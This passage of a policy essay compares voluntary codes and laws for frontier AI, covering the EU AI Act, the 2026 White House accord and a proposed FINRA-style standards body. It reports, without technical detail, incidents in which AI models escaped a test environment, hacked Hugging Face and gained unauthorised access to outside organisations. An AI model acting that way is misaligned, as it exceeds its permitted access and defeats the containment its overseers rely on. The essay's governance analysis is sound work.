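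Two incidents from the summer have become the main test of this arrangement. OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

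Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This is a small example of what a legal backstop adds, because under the White House or Seoul commitments, a government unhappy with a company's answer could only have asked again.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission wanted further details, including how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only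 that it was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

An investigation may depend on whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the code's commitments on risks during development would again be voluntary for models not yet on the market.

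Resources are another limit. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission has tried to give itself more time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under draft rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

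The EU did delay other parts of the Act. In July 2026 it adopted an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were late. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and those for systems built into products in August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The core duties for general-purpose models did not change. A code for these models was finished by the time the duties took effect, which may have helped keep this part of the law on schedule.

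### The disinformation code

In April 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms to write a code on disinformation and said it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed one that October. A panel of media organisations, researchers and consumer groups reviewed the text and complained that it had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement. In 2020 the Commission found that platforms applied the code unevenly and gave researchers too little data to check the results.

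In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. In June 2022, when the law was nearly finished, the signatories agreed a much more detailed code with 44 commitments. Since July 2025 the code has counted as a code of conduct under the Act, and independent auditors must check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have accepted.

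Platforms choose which of the code's commitments to accept. Twitter left the code in May 2023. In January 2025, shortly before the Commission recognised the code under the Act, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. Legal backing made the remaining commitments more serious but also gave companies a reason to promise less. The AI code limits this selection by having companies sign whole chapters, though they can still leave out chapters they dislike, as xAI did.

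Leaving a code does not end a company's legal duties. In December 2023, seven months after Twitter (now X) left the code, the Commission opened proceedings against the company that covered, among other things, how well it was countering information manipulation. The platforms had operated under a voluntary code for about four years before the Digital Services Act became law. It is hard to say whether the code delayed the Act, which also covers illegal content, advertising and much else that would have taken years to negotiate.

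### Does the backstop stop industry from weakening the rules?

Companies cannot use a voluntary code to forestall a law that already exists. The AI Act was in force when the experts began drafting the code, and its duties would apply whether or not a company signed. But companies could still press for a less demanding code, and the Commission had a reason to listen. If no major developer had signed a strict code, the AI Office would have had to assess each company's own method separately, with limited staff.

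An example with invented numbers shows how much influence this gives companies. Suppose following the code costs a company €10 million a year. If it doesn't sign, it spends €11 million: €8 million on safety measures that the AI Office will accept, and €3 million on lawyers and paperwork to prove that they are adequate. Signing is cheaper by €1 million. If the drafters add a requirement that costs €2 million, signing becomes more expensive by €1 million and the company refuses. The drafters therefore cannot make the code much stricter than what the AI Office would accept from a company that hasn't signed.

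The result changes if the AI Office holds non-signatories to the code's standard. A company outside the code would then pay €12 million for safety and €3 million for proof, so it would sign even the stricter version. How the Commission treats Meta may therefore affect what it can ask of other companies when it revises the code. No assessment of Meta's alternative appears to be public.

The code's text gives mixed evidence of industry influence. The experts dropped performance indicators, made some risks less central and limited what companies must publish, all of which suited the companies. But they kept outside evaluation and the duty not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, although both requirements burden developers and most legislators in the United States gave them up. The final code is clearly stricter than the voluntary frameworks it resembles. It is much harder to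 judge whether it is weaker than the rules the Commission would have written alone, since the Commission never drafted any.

Companies will have further chances to influence the details. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Providers may also rely on the code only until the EU has a formal technical standard, which industry experts usually help to write.

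## Did the 2026 White House pledge take the place of federal law?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Congress was not close to passing a law that the accord could have replaced. The senators negotiating the bill most likely to pass had already said their talks had stalled, and Trump opposed legislation. But the Speaker of the House pointed to the companies' principles when reporters asked him about a law, and the accord may matter more in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

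### The fight over state laws

Much of the federal debate about AI since 2025 has been about whether states may regulate it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium. Republican leaders looked for another way to pass similar language that autumn, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress did not adopt it.

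In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. A president cannot override state laws by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposed federal law to preempt conflicting state laws, and the White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026.

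On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with new duties for developers. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal programmes into law, as Kelley notes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

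The same month, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models before releasing them.

### What the companies signed

Trump published the September document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here is simply the president's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It runs to one page, most of which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

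1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
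4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

The pledge's four layers set no deadlines and no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous. They do not require a company to publish its audits or tell the government about an incident. They also omit a promise that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI made in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or release a model whose risks are too high. The pledge states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

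The accord's promise of an outside audit goes further than the companies' earlier commitments, but the Illinois law and the June House draft had already included audit requirements. Unlike the Illinois law, the accord does not specify what makes an auditor independent. As in Illinois, the auditor has to judge only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strict enough.

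The board committee could be a more substantial change. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Directors who heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. However, the accord does not explicitly give the committee the power to stop a release, and the committee's reports stay inside the company. By contrast, the six securities firms that wrote the 1995 derivatives framework sent quarterly reports to two federal agencies.

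The accord mentions legislation only briefly. It says that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and that the companies will take them whether or not a law requires it. This is weaker than the 2023 text, under which the commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. Legislators who support a law could use the new wording to argue that requiring the audits should add little burden if companies intend to carry them out anyway, but opponents could reply that such a law would also achieve little.

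The signatories and the White House described the accord's purpose differently. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start and said "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as treating the job as done.

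### Warner's bill on the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. The table compares the bill's main terms, as reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), with the accord and the state laws.

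| | White House accord | Warner's bill | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies | A federal board | Each company, on subjects listed in the law |
| Safety plan | Internal controls | Compulsory | Compulsory and public |
| Government access before release | No | At least 45 days | No |
| Reporting serious incidents to government | No | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two, and 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
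| Enforcement | None | Federal | State attorneys general |

Warner's bill would have codified early access as a legal duty, whereas the June order had left it voluntary.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill did not have a number yet, so Warner was probably trying more to pressure Republicans than to pass it. Cruz's objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

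Cruz objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges" instead. He also said that a federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, that Congress should not legislate hastily or in private, and that the United States was in a race with China. Roll Call does not report him citing the accord or claiming that the companies were already doing enough. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

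### When did the Senate talks stall?

Senators were already disagreeing over how far a safety law should go nearly three weeks before the accord, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). At the time, their bill was the most likely to produce action that year. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that every signatory wanted a voluntary code in order to avoid a law, although a company may also support a bill because it expects a mild one.

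Pressure for a law was growing at the same time. On 15 September, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected progress to be slow. According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, Warner had planned to bring the safety bill to the Senate floor on 24 September, five days before the accord.

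Early on the 29th, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November elections. The White House released the accord later that day, so the signed text cannot have caused the delay. News of the coming meeting might have made senators less inclined to hurry, but the dispute was already public on 10 September and can be explained without it.

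The companies had also been making voluntary commitments since 2023, which could have reduced the pressure for a law long before the accord. Cruz's stated reasons do not support this explanation either. They concern who should have the power to regulate and what should happen to state laws, which Congress had been fighting over since the moratorium.

### Did anyone cite the accord against a law?

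Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closest to treating the pledge as a substitute for federal law. After lunch with Trump and the executives, he told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation or describe a future bill. He instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. A Speaker has great influence over which bills reach a vote in the House, so his remarks are better evidence of substitution than a lobbyist's claim that a code makes a law unnecessary.

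Johnson had other reasons, however. According to Duball, he said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". He also had no bill close to passing that he could drop because of the accord. Unlike GAO, which explained why it was withdrawing its own recommendation that Congress regulate derivatives dealers, Johnson was explaining why he would continue to wait.

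Trump relied on the companies' good character more than on the text they had signed. When asked why people should trust them to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Neither this argument nor Greenspan's defence of derivatives dealers depended on a code.

Some senators took self-regulation as a reason to do more. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, thought one meeting would not settle the question. He wanted to know which "self-imposed regs" the industry could work within, and suggested they might lead to a form of certification. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued that Congress should not rely on voluntary promises.

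The less likely Congress was to pass a law in 2026, the less effect the accord could have had in preventing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress had a 5 per cent chance of passing a frontier safety law that year. An accord that eliminated that chance would have prevented a law in one case out of 20. If the chance in 2027 is 30 per cent, an accord that only halves it would prevent a law in three cases out of 20.

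A weak threat of legislation would also help to explain why the pledge requires so little. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms promise less when a law is less likely, and these companies made their pledge to a president who did not want a law. They had other reasons to sign something, including public alarm after the summer's hacking incidents and an approaching election.

### The arguments for and against the accord

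The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published one of the more favourable assessments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. Companies could begin work on all four layers at once, while the Senate could not agree on a bill and the Illinois audits would not start until 2028. Signatories also have the same commitments everywhere in the country, without the fight over preemption that contributed to the June draft's failure. But the accord is faster than legislation only if the companies act quickly, and they set themselves no deadline.

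Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine them, yet the accord relies on outsiders to do so. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that innovation and safety do not conflict. If he is right, companies have less need of a law to make them careful, but such a law would also do them little harm.

Schatz questioned whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, said the company would delay its share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence. This suggests that restraint does conflict with financial interests, but that the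 conflict does not always lead companies to rush.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further than Schatz and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm. The accord does little about the race. It covers six companies and does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments. Companies that stay out can free ride on the audits of those that signed.

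Existing law still applies to the signatories. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in a California court, which alleges that an attack by OpenAI's models on the Hugging Face platform broke a state law on computer access. A public promise can also create some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. That might include a company that advertised audits it never carried out. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission.

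### Congress after the midterms

Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner promised to keep pressing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On the day of the accord, Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing before release for national security reasons. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a code would prevent a campaign for a law by making its supporters lose interest. So the accord did not work this way on the law's main supporters.

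By early December Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a general preemption of state AI laws. The November elections changed the outlook for both, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects differences between states to remain. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Investors may have been pricing in stricter AI rules, but they also had to consider what the new Congress would do about data centres.

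A Democratic majority does not guarantee a law, because Trump can veto a bill and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. Preemption is also still an obstacle. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with state laws, but House Democrats rejected a draft that did so, even though a Democrat had helped write it. Still, the new Congress will be a better test of the accord than the old one was. If a bill with real support fails and its opponents cite the companies' audits, the case that the accord forestalled legislation will be much stronger. The accord will look more like a draft of federal law if a bill includes the four layers.

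### Britain's missing testing law

In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the aim in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, but did not name a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding.

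Those agreements dated from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had been testing models on that basis. Kyle's plan was therefore an unusually clear case of turning voluntary commitments into law.

The government never introduced the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. Ministers later talked about a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which made agreement harder, and the plan for a testing law lapsed. If the report was right, ministers held back the British law partly because of American policy, so the two countries are not independent evidence of how voluntary codes work.

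The Dumfries House Principles, Britain's newest voluntary text on AI, date from December 2026. They came two years after Kyle's promise, so they cannot be the reason the bill failed to appear, although they may make its absence easier to defend. The Bletchley agreements are a more plausible cause of delay. Government researchers already had access to some of the most advanced models, so ministers could put off a law without losing that access straight away. But the agreements had also given Kyle something definite to write into law. By waiting, the government gave up the power to insist on a test when a developer refuses one.

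## Could an industry-run standards body replace a regulator?

Private bodies do much of the everyday policing of American stockbrokers and nuclear power plants, but each works alongside a government agency that can step in when the private body fails. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI under federal oversight. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up such a body without federal oversight.

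### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested basing the standards body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokers. AI companies would provide most of the money. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

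The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, regardless of where the model came from or whether its weights were public. Weaker models, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

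Companies would begin by voluntarily sharing each model for review "up to 30 days before release". This sets no minimum, so a company could comply by sharing a model the day before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis sets no date for this change and does not say who would decide that the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, called for "a clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

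AI companies had a recent reason to want a predictable procedure. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its next model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the demands were excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The same report says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The background threat in this case was therefore partly that the government would issue more improvised orders, which it could do without waiting for Congress.

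Some supporters saw the body as a substitute for a regulator. Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, Kahn reports. In August, Sacks dismissed a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, according to Fortune (2026).

### Amodei's aviation model

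*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published a month before Hassabis's proposal, proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

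A more detailed framework published the same month by Anthropic (2026) covers developers whose models need more than 10^25 computing operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

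The framework is less firm about blocking models than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It lists fines, bans on further releases and restrictions on existing models as options, and says governments could begin with a lighter approach. It still gives the final decision to a public agency or a court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's framework, also from June, does not let the evaluator block a release.

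One objection to an agency is that politicians may misuse it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The abrupt orders of June give this argument some force. Anthropic proposes to address this by confining the agency to a short list of violations, requiring it to treat similar models alike and letting developers challenge its decisions in court.

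Amodei does not think a private body would be enough. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

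### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic has nevertheless been helping to plan a standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported on 13 September that Anthropic had been discussing one with OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI confirmed this two days later. The three companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

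The companies tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

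This history counts against the simplest version of the forestalling argument, that companies create a private body to keep the government out. These companies asked for government involvement and went ahead when they did not get it. But once the Authority exists, opponents of a law could still cite it as a reason not to pass the law, whatever its founders intended.

Other developers objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later Meta signed the White House accord, which promised audits but created no common body to set standards for them. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*,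 2026).

Cohere competes with these companies, but its complaint has some basis. The three largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. Startups would find certification much harder, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Hassabis also suggests that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development. Rivals that arranged one among themselves might break antitrust law, but a statute could remove that risk.

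### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from federal law. In 1938 Congress let associations of brokers register with the SEC and discipline their members. Membership was optional until 1983, when Congress required nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join an association. FINRA is now the only such association open to ordinary securities brokers, so a firm it expels loses most of its business. FINRA can also fine or suspend firms and bar individuals from the industry.

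The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that a private body probably could not constitutionally put a firm out of business without government review. A private AI body with the power to keep models off the market could face the same objection.

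| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law | None at first, a binding requirement later | None | A new federal law |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | Later, to release models in the US | No | Yes, above set thresholds |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out | Fines, possibly blocked releases |
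| Government's role | SEC oversees | Federal oversight | None | An agency enforces |

The Standards Authority would resemble FINRA mainly in who pays for it and who writes the rules. Unless its members sign contracts that let it punish them, it could probably only expel a company or publish a bad result, and the company could keep releasing models.

The federal government could not easily supply the missing powers by executive order. The SEC oversees FINRA under securities law, which does not cover AI model testing. Other agencies oversee similar bodies for futures dealers and electricity grid reliability, each under its own statute. Compulsory membership would therefore almost certainly require an act of Congress.

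### Why a self-regulator enforces too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry organisation that investigates its members for fraud and aims to maximise their profits. In the model, the organisation investigates less often than customers would choose, and a threat of government enforcement makes it investigate more.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a broker can cheat a customer out of 18. An investigation always catches a cheat, who then loses both the 18 and the fee. If the chance of an investigation is 60 per cent and the fee is 12, a cheat has a 40 per cent chance of keeping 30. That is worth 12 on average, the same as an honest broker earns. A broker who charged less would earn more by cheating than by being honest, so customers could not trust that broker, and competition cannot push the fee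 below 12.

Fewer investigations make cheating more tempting, so a broker needs a higher fee to stay honest. The table assumes that an investigation costs 50 and that customers pay for it.

| Chance of investigation | Lowest fee that keeps brokers honest | Average cost of investigations | Customer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 50% | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| 40% | 27 | 20 | 47 |
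| 30% | 42 | 15 | 57 |

Customers would choose an investigation rate of 60 per cent, because it costs them least overall. The brokers prefer 30 per cent, which brings them 42 per customer instead of 12. If the service is worth 57 to customers, the organisation cannot set the rate any lower, because customers would stop using brokers. Members profit from weak enforcement even if nobody cheats, because controlling the investigations lets otherwise competitive brokers keep their fees high.

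Now suppose the government can step in and raise the chance of an investigation to 60 per cent, at an extra cost of 5 per customer. Stepping in is worthwhile only if customers pay more than 47. The organisation therefore investigates 40 per cent of the time, its members earn 27 and the government never acts. If stepping in cost only 1, the organisation would have to investigate half the time. If it cost 15 or more, the threat would make no difference.

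As in Maxwell and colleagues' model, the industry does just enough to keep others from acting. A self-regulator may therefore seem to work well without the government even though it is responding to a threat of intervention that the government never has to carry out. That threat is strongest when an agency already has the staff, information and legal power to take over, and the Standards Authority would begin with no such agency to back it.

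The model may also overestimate how well self-regulation would work for AI. Customers of dishonest brokers can take their business elsewhere, which sets a minimum level of enforcement even without a government. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may not be customers of the company whose AI system helped cause it, so they can't apply the same pressure.

### FINRA's record

Some evidence suggests that FINRA enforces too little. Kahn quotes its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to risky firms, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. However, SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, and one year is a short trial.

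In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found work at other firms. FINRA could have barred more of them. But the researchers relied on disciplinary records that FINRA publishes, and AI companies have no comparable public record.

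This evidence fits the model, but it does not show that a government agency would do better. The SEC received several detailed complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and repeatedly examined his business without discovering his fraud. FINRA's fines are not always trivial either. In 2021 it fined the broker Robinhood $57 million, about 6 per cent of the firm's revenue the year before.

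### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Every company that operates an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their competitors did, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

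*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that US nuclear companies policed one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because an accident at any plant could threaten them all. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This decline cannot be credited to INPO alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

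INPO also needed the NRC's help at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management it had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's chief executive and president left early in 1988.

INPO did delay one binding rule for several years, even with a regulator in place, and its voluntary programme later supplied much of the rule's content. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training plant workers. Instead of regulations, the NRC published a policy statement in 1985 that relied on INPO's programme for accrediting training. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the policy statement was not enough, because Congress had called for binding requirements. In 1993 the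 NRC adopted a rule requiring the same systematic approach to training that INPO used for accreditation.

INPO seems to have demanded more than was necessary to keep the government away, which DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model does not predict. Shared risk may explain this, and frontier developers have some of the same incentive, since the hacking incidents of summer 2026 increased pressure on the whole industry. But in INPO's early years most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers and close a reactor for repairs without losing those customers to a rival. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to its competitors.

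### Substitute for law or arm of it?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after Hassabis's proposal, argues that choosing a FINRA-style body matters less than how that body is designed. The answers to several of the open questions it identifies would also determine whether the body replaces a law or helps to enforce one.

Access to models is probably the most important thing that legal authority would give an industry-run standards body. Outside evaluators now need each company's permission, which covers one release at a time and comes with a confidentiality agreement. A standards body in that position could examine only what companies let it see, however independent its board. Companies can volunteer much more, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators access close to an employee's. But a company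 can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become embarrassing. A body with legal authority would have a right to see every frontier model, including those of companies that had not joined.

Industry funding creates another problem. The council compares an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public board members outnumber those from industry, but critics worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest can change over time. The council would not let AI companies pay for writing the standards, but they could fund testing equipment shared by all evaluators. Hassabis and Anthropic would allow some industry funding, although Anthropic suggests pooling it so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

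The body would also need to work closely with the government to handle what it learned. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. FINRA has never had to handle findings of this kind. A wholly private body might not have the security clearances to discuss them with the agencies that need to know. But if intelligence agencies controlled the body too tightly, the public and foreign governments would have less reason to trust it.

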